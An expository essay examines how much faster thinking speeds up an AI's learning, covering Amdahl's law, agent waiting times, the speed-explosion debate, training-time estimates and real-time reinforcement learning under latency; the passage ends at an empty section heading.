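# Faster minds in a real-time world: how much extra thinking speed speeds up learning

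## What a faster mind is, and what it learns from

An artificial agent improves by computing on the results of its own actions, a teacher's example and advice, or a store of records. Engineers can make the computing faster, but they have much less control over how fast this information arrives from outside. Suppose a machine that thinks a thousand times faster than a person becomes an apprentice to a human cabinetmaker. The master takes ten minutes to cut a dovetail joint, and in that time the machine does as much thinking as a person would in a week of thinking day and night. A one-minute spoken answer is equivalent to nearly seventeen hours for the machine, and the twelve hours the glue needs to set are equivalent to five hundred days.

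A human apprentice might need five years to learn the trade. If learning sped up in proportion to thinking, the machine would need less than two days. But in two days the master may finish only one small cabinet, so the machine would have seen only one made. The actual time lies somewhere between two days and five years, depending on how much of an apprenticeship is thinking, how much is waiting, and whether extra thought can replace some of the waiting.

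Wall-clock time is time on an ordinary clock outside the agent. Subjective time is the amount of computation the agent has done, measured in the seconds it would have needed without the speed-up. This definition applies whether or not the machine feels time passing. Subjective time equals wall-clock time multiplied by the speed-up factor, *s*. Experience here means anything from outside the agent that it learns from, and the experience rate is the amount of new experience that arrives per unit of wall-clock time. Raising *s* doesn't change the experience rate, so the machine gets less experience per subjective hour. If a master makes forty corrections an hour, an apprentice sped up a thousandfold receives one every twenty-five subjective hours. The theorist Marcus Hutter has analysed what changes when the mind, the world or both speed up.

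### The loop between agent and environment

AI researchers describe a learner and its surroundings as a loop. The agent is whatever chooses what to do, and the environment is everything else, here the wood, the tools and the master. On each turn, the environment supplies an observation, such as a camera image of a half-cut joint. The agent computes and picks an action, such as moving the chisel two millimetres to the left. The next observation shows whether the wood split, and sometimes comes with a score. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on observations, and learning means changing that policy based on what happened. A trial is one attempt at a task, from start to outcome.

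In every turn, therefore, the agent computes and the environment responds, and a faster clock shortens only the agent's part. Programmers who use AI agents see this daily. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, describes an agent that writes code, uses a tool, checks the result and decides what to do next, with a model that generates text up to eight times faster than in its standard mode. The faster model reduces the time spent writing and deciding, but it doesn't shorten a five-minute test run.

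An environment does not have to be physical, as the test program shows, and some environments run on computers that engineers can also speed up. Thinking adds no experience, however long it lasts, though an agent may get more out of its old observations by going over them again.

### Imitation, reinforcement learning and education

The information an agent needs from outside depends on how people develop it. In imitation, the learner copies demonstrations, each of which records what a master observed and then did. Training adjusts the learner's policy to make the master's action more probable given the same observation. Formally, the learner maximises the sum of log π(*a* | *o*) over all recorded pairs of observation *o* and action *a*, where π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that its policy assigns to that action. The learner need not act while it studies. Language models acquire much of their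 knowledge this way, by learning to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. That text already exists, so a faster learner can go through it as fast as the hardware allows, whereas a live demonstration lasts as long as the master takes to perform it. More study also can't teach the learner what the demonstrations leave out. A good cabinetmaker seldom lets a joint go badly wrong, so the demonstrations contain few recoveries, and a learner that makes one small error can soon be in a situation that the master never showed.

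In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, and the environment, or a person or program that judges the result, returns a number called the reward. Training makes actions that led to high rewards more likely, aiming to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over a trial. Nobody has to know how to do the task, provided that somebody or something can recognise success. The agent also chooses its own actions, so it can seek out experience it lacks. But it has to wait for the consequences. If a joint can be tested only after the glue has set, each trial takes twelve hours. And if the agent receives only a single reward at the end of the trial, it can't tell from that number which of a hundred cuts spoiled the joint.

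Education, in the sense of instruction and correction, requires a teacher who explains, chooses the next exercise and responds to the particular learner's mistakes. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of the field, proposed something similar for teaching a machine English. The machine would start with very simple sentences and move on to harder ones after it had learned to respond properly, as a child does. He thought learning was essential because the meaning of words shifts with context in too many ways to program by hand. Instruction can save a lot of trial and error. An apprentice who is told that the saw should run on the waste side of the line doesn't have to ruin ten boards to find out. A fast learner can read explanations in a textbook at its own speed, but corrections of its own attempts can't be written in advance, because the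 teacher has to wait for each attempt, look at it, think and reply. A human teacher's working speed therefore directly limits how fast the learner can learn from corrections.

Most advanced systems mix these methods. A typical language model first learns to imitate text, then practises on automatically graded tasks and adjusts to people's judgements of its answers. A faster clock can therefore help much more at one stage of its training than at another.

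### Three meanings of "faster"

"Faster" can mean three things for an AI. The first is serial speed, which is how quickly steps of thought follow one another when each needs the result of the one before. The speed-up factor *s* is a ratio of serial speeds. The second is the number of copies. An operator can run a thousand apprentices at ordinary speed, and together they do a thousand hours of thinking every hour, though none of them follows any line of thought for more than that hour. Whether they also learn more quickly depends on what each of them gets to see. The third is total computation, the number of arithmetic operations per second, however the operator arranges them. A thousandfold increase in total computation can run a thousand copies, one much larger model that needs more computation for each step, or, if the hardware permits, one model a thousand times faster.

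In an afterthought to his essay, Solomonoff wrote that two scientists working more or less independently have about twice the productivity of one, but that multiplying a single machine's capacity by *n* should raise its productivity by much more than a factor of *n*. He reasoned that the machine's parts have rapid and detailed access to one another, while human colleagues have to communicate by talking. He gave no measurement to support this expectation.

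A chip's clock rate measures none of these quantities, although people often use it as a stand-in for the speed of thought. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI theorists Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, compares transistors that switch billions of times a second with neurons that fire at most about a hundred times a second. The page argues that an AI could think 10,000 times faster than a human even if its transistors had to switch a thousand times to match a single firing of a neuron. It adds that the thousand is not a prediction. But a unit of machine thought actually takes an enormous number of clock ticks.

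A language model, for example, produces its output one token (a word or a fragment of one) at a time, and each token depends on all those before it. For each token, the model must run through its layers in order. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the speed of a typical large model on a graphics processor. The model has about 100 layers, each with at least two large matrix multiplications that must be done one after the other, and a multiplication that makes good use of the chip takes about 100 microseconds. Two hundred of these take 20 milliseconds, which allows 50 tokens a second. The chip's clock ticks about a billion times a second, or about 20 million times per token.

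Designers have since exceeded that limit, largely by reducing the delay in fetching data. A chip has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory for each new token, and Amazon's newest chip keeps them in memory on the chip itself, according to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026). Amazon's language model Ergo generates a little over 400 tokens a second on the company's ordinary processor and up to 2,200 with the new one. Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo open-weight AI model and Trainium3SR chip* reports that Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters, of which it uses about 55 billion at a time, and that the fast mode runs at about 5.5 times the standard speed. The model stays the same and only the delay per step changes, so this is a speed-up factor in the strict sense, with *s* = 5.5. Small models go faster still. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports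 3,431 tokens a second for a model of 31 billion parameters on a machine that served one request at a time. That figure is of little use for judging Ergo, because the extra speed of a smaller model usually comes with some loss of quality.

At roughly three words for every four tokens, 2,200 tokens a second is 1,650 words a second, several hundred times the pace of human speech. By this measure, the thousandfold apprentice is not far away. But the measure is crude, because a model may need many more words than a person to reach the same conclusion.

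Serial speed is also much lower than the combined output of a data centre. NVIDIA's *数据中心深度学习的推理性能*, a Chinese-language page of benchmark results, lists 1,046,150 tokens a second for 72 chips that together run a model of 120 billion parameters. The chips reach this total by working on many requests at once. Matching it would take about 2,600 streams at Ergo's standard speed, but the combined output doesn't make a single long chain of reasoning finish any sooner.

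### The speed explosion

The idea that machine thought might accelerate without limit is older than any of this hardware. It combines Moore's law, the observation that computing power doubles at regular intervals, with the possibility that computers will do the research that produces better computers.

Solomonoff put the idea into two equations. Let *c* be the size of the computer science community, human and artificial, with *c* = 1 at the start; let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Spending adds researchers at the rate d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*, and researchers improve computing at the rate d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*. Solomonoff set the constant *A* so that the human community alone would double *x* every four years. Combined, the equations give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Because the growth rate depends on *c*², *c* reaches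 infinity in a finite time for any positive *R*. If each year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at starting prices, this takes about 11 years. Solomonoff regarded the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but he thought hundredfold growth in that time very likely.

Yudkowsky gave a shorter version in a 1996 essay, in which computing speed doubles every two years of work. Once artificial researchers match human ones, they do the work, and each doubling makes them twice as fast, so the next two subjective years of work take half as much wall-clock time. The doublings then take two years, one year, six months, three months and so on, which adds up to four years for an unlimited number of doublings.

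The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), named this the speed explosion and distinguished it from the intelligence explosion, in which each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. He treats the two as logically independent, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. On his definition, a gain in speed alone does not count as a gain in intelligence. He also expects the laws of physics to stop either process short of infinity. Chalmers credits the speed argument to Solomonoff, but in the terms used above, Solomonoff wrote about copies, whereas Yudkowsky wrote about serial speed. In Solomonoff's equations, the number of artificial researchers grows as computing gets cheaper, but none of them thinks faster.

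Both versions rely on the unstated premise that research, and the learning that goes into it, speeds up by the same factor as thought or grows in proportion to the number of thinkers. Neither contains a term for experience. Yet human engineers spend part of the two years it takes them to double the speed of computers waiting for factories to make trial chips and for measurements to come back. The economist Robin Hanson identified this gap within the year. Hanson (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a mailing list of futurists, asked for a more detailed argument that computing power would double every two subjective years. Responding to later criticism, Yudkowsky (1998) wrote in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that the scenario was an illustration of positive feedback and not a plausible course of events. He listed nanotechnology, quantum computing and gains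 in intelligence as missing from it, all of which he expected to make progress faster, but he did not list waiting for results.

History gives some reason to doubt that progress follows the speed of thought so closely. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, a debate about the novelist Vernor Vinge's predictions, includes one contributor's point that progress sped up greatly over a hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed. This shows that other things matter, though not that speed is worthless. A recent case points to a real but unmeasured benefit. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol runs up to 14× faster with Ultrafast mode* (2026) includes OpenAI's claim that research teams that would normally run experiments overnight and read the results in the morning could now get through several rounds in a working day. OpenAI did not say how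 many rounds, and the work consisted of searches and data queries, where the environment is itself a computer.

*Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page on Yudkowsky and Soares's If Anyone Builds It website, now grants that the premise fails in its strict form. It compares the problem to a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip gets only two and a half times faster. No car could make it more than three times faster. The page argues that the analogy exaggerates the loss, because extra driving can't shorten the time in the shop, while a thinker with time to spare may find the answer in old observations or devise a quicker test. How far this helps the cabinetmaker's apprentice depends on how much the apprentice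 can work out about wood from joints already seen.

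## Speeding up the mind, the world or both

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) considers the effect of speed alone by changing the pace of an agent and its environment together, then of each separately.

If the apprentice, the master, the wood and the glue all run a thousand times faster, nothing changes from inside the workshop. The glue still takes twelve hours by any clock there, and the apprentice gets as many corrections per subjective hour as before. To an observer outside, a five-year apprenticeship ends in less than two days. The apprentice learns a thousand times faster because experience also arrives a thousand times faster. Engineers can come close to this only where the environment is a program.

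Speeding up only the environment has the same effect, for the agent, as slowing the agent down. More information reaches it per subjective hour, so it has less time to think about each piece. An apprentice who used to spend most of the day waiting will learn faster, but one who could already barely follow the master may learn less from each lesson.

The remaining case is a faster agent in an unchanged environment. Hutter concludes that such an agent gets less information per unit of its own time but can reflect more on each observation before it acts. He leaves open how far this reflection can go. The extra speed need not hurt the agent, because observations arrive at the same wall-clock times as before, and it could idle between them and learn at the old rate. Any gain depends on how useful the extra thinking is.

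### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose that learning a skill takes *n* trials, one after another. In each trial the learner waits a time *e* for the environment to do its part and then thinks for a time *c* about the result. Without any speed-up, the whole course takes *n*(*e* + *c*). A speed-up factor *s* divides only the thinking, so the total becomes

*n*(*e* + *c*/*s*).

The learner finishes (*e* + *c*)/(*e* + *c*/*s*) times as fast, which is the old total time divided by the new one. The number of trials cancels out. As *s* grows, *c*/*s* shrinks towards zero and the ratio rises towards (*e* + *c*)/*e*, or 1 + *c*/*e*, which no speed-up of the thinking can exceed.

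*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the example of a cook who bakes a hundred soufflés one by one and refines the technique after each. If each soufflé needs 60 minutes of baking and 10 minutes of thought, the hundred soufflés take 7,000 minutes, or about 117 hours. A cook who thinks ten times faster finishes in just under 102 hours, and one who thinks a thousand times faster finishes in 100 hours and one minute. The baking alone takes 100 hours, so faster thinking can speed up the learning by at most one sixth. The first tenfold increase in thinking speed gives nine tenths of the possible saving, and any further increase saves less than two hours more. A faster oven could save far more time. If the baking time shrank towards nothing while the cook thought at the ordinary pace, the hundred soufflés would take about 17 hours.

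Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl of IBM. If a fraction *p* of a job's running time benefits from an improvement and that part becomes *s* times faster, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Setting *p* = *c*/(*e* + *c*) gives the formula for the cook. Amdahl (1967), which contains no equations, argued against machines built from many processors because about 40% of the instructions in ordinary computing jobs were housekeeping that had to run in sequence. At that share, adding processors could make a job at most two and a half times faster. Amdahl thought that a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve the share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, so he put the upper limit for such a machine at five to seven times.

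Large parallel computers still became common later, and Justin Rattner of Intel gave one reason in a note printed with a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper. The law assumes a problem of fixed size, but on larger problems the sequential part can become a negligible share of the work, and then many processors are very efficient. A fast-thinking cook can similarly think a thousand times as much about each soufflé in the same ten minutes. But this extra thought is useful only if it improves the next soufflé, whereas a larger computation may be useful in itself.

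### How much of an agent's time is waiting

The ratio *c*/*e* varies widely between tasks, and several groups have measured it for software agents. Most of these measurements are of agents doing tasks rather than learning them, but the arithmetic is the same.

At the high end, *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) puts the model's share of running time at 71 to 98%, depending on the task and the model. An infinitely fast model would make these agents between 3.4 and 50 times faster. *SPORK* (2026) reports the share of time spent waiting for tools: 16% on a test with simulated company databases, 19% on one with live web searches, and 37% on one where the agent searches and also reads web pages. On the last test, an infinitely fast model would make the agent 2.7 times faster, and a model 5.5 times faster, like the fast mode of Amazon's Ergo, would make it about twice as fast. In *AgentCgroup*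 (2026), where agents work in containers (sealed-off software environments) and spend much of their tool time running tests, reasoning takes only 40 to 45% of the total time, so even instant reasoning would make them less than twice as fast. Much of the remaining time goes to starting the container and the agent.

These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the share depends on the equipment as well as the task. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten kinds of agent with the same instruments and found that tools and environments took the largest or nearly the largest share of the time in five. They point out that the same application can look limited by its model or by its tools, depending on which is slow.

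So the limit tightens as models get faster. An agent that spends 2% of its time waiting could in principle become 50 times faster. If its model speeds up tenfold, the agent finishes about eight and a half times sooner, but waiting now takes up 17% of its time, and speeding up the model further can make the agent at most six times faster again. An agent that gains a lot from today's faster chips will gain less from the next ones unless its tools also get faster.

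Similar delays occur while a model is learning. In reinforcement learning, a system has to reset the environment before each new trial, and *RollArt* (2025) reports that when environments time out, these resets take 78% of the time spent on trials. Making everything else instantaneous would then speed up the trials by a factor of only 1.3. Engineers can fix this software fault, but they can't do the same for a physical delay like the time glue takes to set.

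### Working while waiting

The formula adds *e* and *c*, as if the learner always stopped thinking during the wait. But while the soufflé is in the oven, the cook can decide what to change if it collapses or if it burns. If all ten minutes of thought fit into the baking time, a trial takes only as long as the baking, and the ordinary cook also finishes in 100 hours. A faster mind then saves no time unless it uses its spare capacity to think better. How much of the thinking the cook can do during the wait depends on how well the cook can foresee the possible results.

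A learner can also work on something else while waiting. A cook who thinks a thousand times faster needs only 0.6 seconds of thought per soufflé, and so could take about 6,000 such courses at once in 6,000 kitchens, turning to each soufflé as it came out. Each course would still last 100 hours, so the cook would learn many more things in that time but none of them much sooner.

Engineers use the same method to train models. *Part II: ROLL Flash* (2025) describes a training system that lets the processors work on other trials while one trial waits for its environment. This cut training from 10.22 to 8.32 hours on a set of programming tasks and from 13.37 to 8.44 hours on ALFWorld, a simulated household. The trials were no shorter, but the processors were idle less often because many trials were in progress at once. A lone cook with one oven who needs each result before starting the next soufflé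 can't use the waiting time this way.

### Needing fewer trials

So far the faster cook has used the extra speed to finish the same thoughts sooner, but the cook could instead still think for ten minutes by the kitchen clock after each soufflé. At a thousandfold speed-up, that is about a week of thought, enough to compare the result with every earlier one and work out which single change would teach the most. If the cook then needs only 20 soufflés instead of 100, the course takes 20 × 70 minutes, or about 23 hours. That is five times as fast as the ordinary cook, whereas thinking the same thoughts more quickly made the course at most a sixth faster.

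The number of trials now depends on the amount of thought. Let *n*(*x*) be the number needed when the learner does *x* subjective minutes of thinking per trial, and let *w* be the wall-clock time this takes, so that *x* = *sw*. The course lasts *n*(*sw*) × (*e* + *w*). Longer pauses shorten the course as long as they save more time by reducing the number of trials than they add. As *s* grows without limit, *w* can shrink towards zero while *x* still increases, and the total approaches *n*<sub>min</sub> × *e*, where *n*<sub>min</sub> is the number of trials that a learner would need even with unlimited thought. If that number is 20 soufflés, the fastest possible cook needs 20 hours. The greatest possible gain is then (*n*/*n*<sub>min</sub>)(1 + *c*/*e*), where *n* is the ordinary cook's number of trials. The second factor is easy to measure with a stopwatch. The first restates the limit that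 Hutter left open and depends on the task and on what the learner knows beforehand. For some tasks, mathematicians can prove lower bounds on *n*<sub>min</sub>.

The fall from 100 soufflés to 20 is an assumption, and evidence on how much thought can replace experience is mixed. *Thinking vs. Doing* (Shen, Bai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a small language model, Gemma 3 12B, on 62 tasks that involved using websites. The model completed about 15% of the tasks when it acted without reasoning first, and 24% when it reasoned briefly before each action. When it was made to think again, up to four times per step, success levelled off at around 26%. The extra thinking changed the chosen action only 15% of the time, and mostly just reordered the same subtasks. Success rose to at least 28% when the model instead checked its work after declaring a task finished, which let it go back and take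 more actions. Shen and colleagues explain that thinking longer "simply reorganizes information that the agent already has", while another action can bring in something new.

This is true on a website, since thinking can't reveal the price on a page that the agent hasn't opened. It's less clear that the result carries over to soufflés, where the cook has already seen what happened and has to work out why. The model was also small, and nobody had trained it to use long thinking well. When it was asked to check again too many times, it changed right answers to wrong ones. The experiment shows that more reflection can soon stop helping, but a better thinker might learn more from the same observations.

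There is evidence that better models get more out of each piece of feedback. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's research group Seed, measured how much agents improve at difficult tasks as they work on them, submit attempts and receive feedback. To separate learning from prior knowledge, it compared how many points models gained in two hours on 18 tasks where their first attempts were similar. Between September 2025 and April 2026, the gain of the best models rose about eightfold, doubling roughly every three months. Newer models turned a larger share of their attempts into improvements, but did not consistently make more attempts.

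In the formula, this is mainly a reduction in *n*, and it's much larger than anything the soufflé cook could get from *c*. But the models differ in their training as well as in how long they think, and a better-trained model may start with a better idea of what to try. *EdgeBench* therefore shows that *n* can fall quickly, but not that faster thinking would make it fall.

When a learner already spends most of its time waiting, large gains have to come from lowering *n* or *e*. A learner can lower *n* by replaying old experience, choosing more informative trials or taking instruction. Engineers can lower *e* by replacing the real environment with a faster simulation, or a human judge with an automatic one. Copies of the learner can also run many trials during a single wait, if the trials don't depend on one another's results. A faster mind doesn't provide any of these directly, though it may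 make some of them easier, for example by giving the learner more time to build a good simulation.

### Thirty subjective years

Estimates of how long it would take to train an AI sometimes overlook this distinction. In a 2020 draft report, the researcher Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy. One of her hypotheses, the lifetime anchor, is that training would take as much computation as a human brain performs while growing up, a period that runs from birth to age 32 in a summary by the research institute Epoch AI. Her central estimate for the brain is about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A billion seconds is a little under 32 years, so the total is about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Cotra calls this "30 subjective years" of training, and she says a brain simulation running at ten times normal speed would complete it in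 three years. She gave the hypothesis a weight of about 5%.

Fast enough machines could perform this amount of computation in a week, but the education would still take as long as the experiences it depends on. A child's brain computes as it watches, listens and moves, so thirty years of thought come with thirty years of experience. If a simulated brain runs ten times faster while its parents, teachers and playmates go on at their usual pace, then after three wall-clock years it has done thirty years of computing but had only three years of experience. It would resemble a three-year-old who has had a very long time to think. The three-year estimate works only in Hutter's case where the agent and the environment speed up together.

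Sleep may be an exception. It takes up about a third of those years, and the brain receives almost no outside information during it. If a fast brain could do in minutes whatever a sleeping brain does for learning, and its teachers worked in shifts, thirty years might become twenty, which would make learning 1.5 times as fast however fast the brain ran.

Recordings and simulations change the calculation much more, because a fast learner can take them in at its own pace. If a fraction *f* of the necessary experience is of this kind and the rest is live, training takes 30 × (*f*/*s* + 1 − *f*) years. If nine tenths can be books, films and virtual worlds, a tenfold speed-up brings the time to 5.7 years and a thousandfold one to just over three. To get below three years, developers would have to reduce the live tenth. How quickly such a system can train therefore depends mostly on *f*, and processor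 speed matters much less after the first factor of ten or so.

### A year of study in a sealed room

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, by the essayist Gwern, considers the opposite case, a learner with plenty of time and no contact with the world. It borrows a device from a Japanese cartoon, a room whose door opens once a day. A full year passes inside during that day, a speed-up of 365. Between openings nothing can enter or leave, not even a message, so the occupants have only what they brought.

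Gwern finds surprisingly few uses for the room. A mathematician might get something done there, and so might analysts at an investment fund who could bring all their data. A drug trial would be impossible without the patients. Programmers could come out after a day with a year's worth of new code, but other people would still have to review it, test it in real conditions and deliver it to customers. Gwern cites Amdahl's law to explain why work that needs the outside world soon takes up nearly all the time. Isolation also has drawbacks, since a researcher whose idea is wrong may spend months on it with no colleague there to object, and the occupants age a year for each day that passes outside.

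But the room speeds up everything inside it, not just the mind. Gwern notes that wine and cheese left there would ripen at a year per day. A cook who took in an oven and enough eggs could bake all hundred soufflés in 117 hours of room time, while only 19 minutes passed outside. A cook whose mind runs a thousand times faster in an ordinary kitchen needs 100 hours. How much the room speeds up learning depends on whether the source of experience is inside with the learner. A student of law or history could bring in much of it as a library.

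Gwern then argues that a human brain emulated on a computer would escape most of the room's drawbacks. It wouldn't age, it could order what it lacked, and it could communicate, though a web page that takes one second to load would seem to take over six minutes. When it had to wait, it could switch to another task or slow itself down. Gwern suspects that people who doubt the value of a speed-up are picturing the sealed room. This fairly answers anyone who thinks a fast mind would be useless, but contact with the world doesn't make results arrive any sooner.

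A research degree shows how much that matters. Suppose a student does three years of work in thirty rounds, each ending with a draft sent to a supervisor who replies a day later. In the sealed room, the door would open thirty times, once for each reply, and the student would come out thirty years older. An emulated student running at 365 times normal speed would do the work in three days and wait thirty days for the replies, finishing in 33 days instead of just over three years. That is 34 times faster, close to the limit of 37.5, because *c* is much larger than *e* here. If the supervisor took two weeks over each draft, the limit would fall to 3.6.

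## When the world moves while the agent is thinking

The soufflé cook and the research student both lose time waiting for something slower than they are. In other tasks, the agent is the slow one. A goalkeeper who takes two seconds to choose a side lets in the goal, and a driver who takes two seconds to decide to brake travels about sixty metres in that time at motorway speed. In such tasks, thinking faster not only saves time but also lets the agent complete actions that a slow agent never could, so it can learn from trying them.

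### The assumption that the world pauses

Most reinforcement learning theory is based on a model called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability *P*(*z*′ | *z*, *a*) that action *a* in state *z* leads to state *z*′. The agent observes *z* and picks *a*, and the state doesn't change until the agent has chosen, however long that takes. This is a good description of chess without a clock. It also describes most simulators, which advance one step when the agent supplies an action and otherwise stay frozen. According to *System1-Arena* (2026), most tests of AI agents on websites, text games, customer support and coding still pause the environment while the model decides.

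A robot's surroundings don't pause. Ramstedt and Pal (2019), in *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, noted that engineers had got round this by freezing a simulated world or by making the choice of action so quick that its duration hardly mattered. They proposed a model in which the state and the action change together. During each time step the world moves under the action *a<sub>t</sub>* that the agent chose earlier, while the agent works out the next one. The probability of arriving at a given new state and new action is

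*P*(*z*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *z<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*) × π(*a*<sub>*t*+1</sub> | *z<sub>t</sub>*, *a<sub>t</sub>*).

The new action takes effect in state *z*<sub>*t*+1</sub>, which the agent had not seen when it chose it. The policy π therefore needs both the last observed state and the action already under way as inputs. Similarly, a driver deciding how to turn the wheel next must consider how it is turned now.

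Ramstedt and Pal proved that this is equivalent to an ordinary turn-based problem with a one-step delay, in which the state includes the pending action. Existing algorithms can therefore still run, but they learn less well. Soft Actor-Critic, then a leading method for controlling simulated robots, did worse on the real-time versions of its usual tasks, probably because each new action affects the world one step later, so the algorithm needs two updates to learn what it could previously learn in one. A new algorithm with the delay built in did better than Soft Actor-Critic in both the real-time and turn-based settings, so part of the harm comes from using a method designed for a world that pauses while the agent thinks.

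### Latency and throughput

An agent can be slow because it chooses few actions per second (low throughput) or because it takes a long time to turn an observation into an action (high latency). High latency means that it acts on old observations. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, tested the two separately on simulated robots. To imitate latency, they made the robot carry out each action several steps after the agent chose it. To imitate low throughput, they let the agent choose only once every few steps and repeated its last action in between. Performance fell in both tests as the number of steps grew. A four-legged robot is much more complicated to control than a pole balanced on a cart, but it coped better with repeated actions, probably because it doesn't fall over as easily.

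A faster clock raises throughput and shortens latency. Extra machines can raise throughput, since each can handle some of the incoming observations, but they don't shorten latency.

Even a small delay can make a safe move fatal. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a game of Snake in which turning left was safe when the model saw the board. The snake moved one square every 667 milliseconds, but the model took 824 milliseconds to answer, so the snake was one square further down when it turned, and the turn led it into a deadly decoy. Pan and colleagues measure the age of an observation separately from the model's response time, because the age also includes any time a finished decision spends waiting for the game to accept it.

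### What a slow agent loses

Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, worked out how much reward an agent must lose in the worst case because it is slow. They define regret as the difference in reward between the agent and the best possible policy acting at every step of the environment. Let *u* be the time between steps of the environment, *d* the time the agent needs for a decision, and *g* the average gap between its actions. When the agent has no action ready, a default behaviour takes over, such as doing nothing or repeating the last action. Over a total time *T*, the regret has three parts.

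- Learning: the agent makes mistakes before it knows better. In the worst case, this costs at least an amount proportional to √(*T*/*g*). The average loss per second shrinks towards zero as the agent goes on learning.
- Inaction: the default behaviour controls *T*/*u* − *T*/*g* of the steps, and in the worst case each of them costs a fixed amount. This loss continues at the same rate for ever, however much the agent learns.
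- Delay: the agent acts on an old observation. In the worst case, this costs at least an amount proportional to (*T*/*g*)(1 − *q<sup>k</sup>*), where *k* is *d*/*u* rounded up, the number of steps that pass during a decision.

*q* measures how predictable the environment is. It is the probability of the most likely next state, for the state and action where that probability is lowest. In a deterministic world, *q* is 1 and the last part disappears, because a good enough policy can infer the current state from an old observation. In any other world, *q<sup>k</sup>* shrinks exponentially as the delay grows. Riemer and colleagues add that randomness matters only if it changes the best action, so an unpredictable flicker in the background does no harm.

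### Staggered processes

An agent that finishes each decision before it starts the next acts once every *d* seconds. If *d* is much longer than *u*, the agent follows its default behaviour nearly all the time. Riemer and colleagues avoid this by running several copies of the model, started at equal intervals. For one copy to finish at every step of the environment, the number of copies needed is *d*/*u* rounded up, so a model that takes twice as long needs twice as many. The starts have to be staggered because copies that started together would also finish together, and all but one of their actions would be wasted.

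To test this, the team simulated a Game Boy, a handheld games console, at its real speed of just under 60 frames a second. One of the games was Pokémon Blue, which they divided into 295 battles and 93 encounters with wild creatures the player has to catch. An agent had to win each encounter before moving on to the next. Making one decision at a time, a network with a million parameters acted every 5 frames, one with 10 million every 8 frames, and one with 100 million every 70 frames.

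Staggering helped the largest of these networks most. The smaller ones had less to gain, because the game can take up to 17 frames to respond to a button. With 100 million parameters, the staggered agent got through the game faster than the agent that made one decision at a time, but made about the same progress per button press. The whole benefit came from pressing more buttons per second, which gave the agent more experience of its own actions in the same wall-clock time.

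Tetris is harder on slow players because the pieces keep falling. Each agent learned from one recorded human game and then played 2,000 games. At the speed of a network with a million parameters or more, agents that made one decision at a time couldn't beat random play. Staggered agents scored much higher, even at the speed of a billion-parameter network, which acts on a view that is 596 frames, or about ten seconds, old. Results on three Atari games depended on how predictable the game was. Agents did better than humans in Krull despite long delays, but in Boxing, where the opponent moves erratically, they couldn't stay at human level once there was a delay.

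These results show that an agent can tolerate delay, but not that a large model plays better than a small one. In the Tetris experiment, every agent used the same small network, and the researchers added the delays that larger networks would have caused. The agents played Pokémon and Tetris far below human level, and Riemer and colleagues expect that more skilful play would suffer more from delay.

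### Running the layers in parallel

Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, make a single network produce actions more often. Normally a network processes one observation through all its layers before it starts on the next. In their method, each layer starts on the next observation as soon as it has passed on its result. If the network has *N* layers that take δ seconds each, an action comes out every δ seconds instead of every *N*δ. On a graphics processor, this made a 100-layer network up to 350% faster. On an ordinary processor, the gain was 6% with ten layers and 1% or less with more than twenty, because coordinating the layers took extra time.

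Each observation still has to go through all *N* layers, so each action responds to an observation that is *N*δ old. Anokin and colleagues reduce this delay by adding shortcuts that carry recent observations past some of the layers. Each action then depends on a fresh observation that the network has processed only a little and on older ones that it has processed more fully. In a maze, for example, information about the walls can take the slow route because walls don't move, while the agent's own position takes the fast one. The delay in the worst-case formula falls from *N*δ to δ.

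They also give the network a record of its own recent actions. Without it, the network can't account for the effects of actions already under way, and even a deterministic world looks random while the policy is changing.

On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the resulting agent did as well as one with no delay, even when each layer took four time steps. On another robot, HalfCheetah, it scored well below the agent with no delay. To find out why, the researchers trained the network to copy an agent without delay that scored 11,000. The copy scored about 7,600, slightly less than the 7,900 the same network had reached by reinforcement learning. This suggests that the problem was the network rather than the training method, since the fast route has too few layers to compute everything the robot needs. On a set of simplified Atari games, the best version reached about half the score of an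 agent without delay. None of the agents had more than five layers, so it isn't clear how well the remedy works in much deeper networks. Faster hardware avoids the compromise because it reduces δ while still letting every observation pass through all the layers.

### Where faster reactions stop helping

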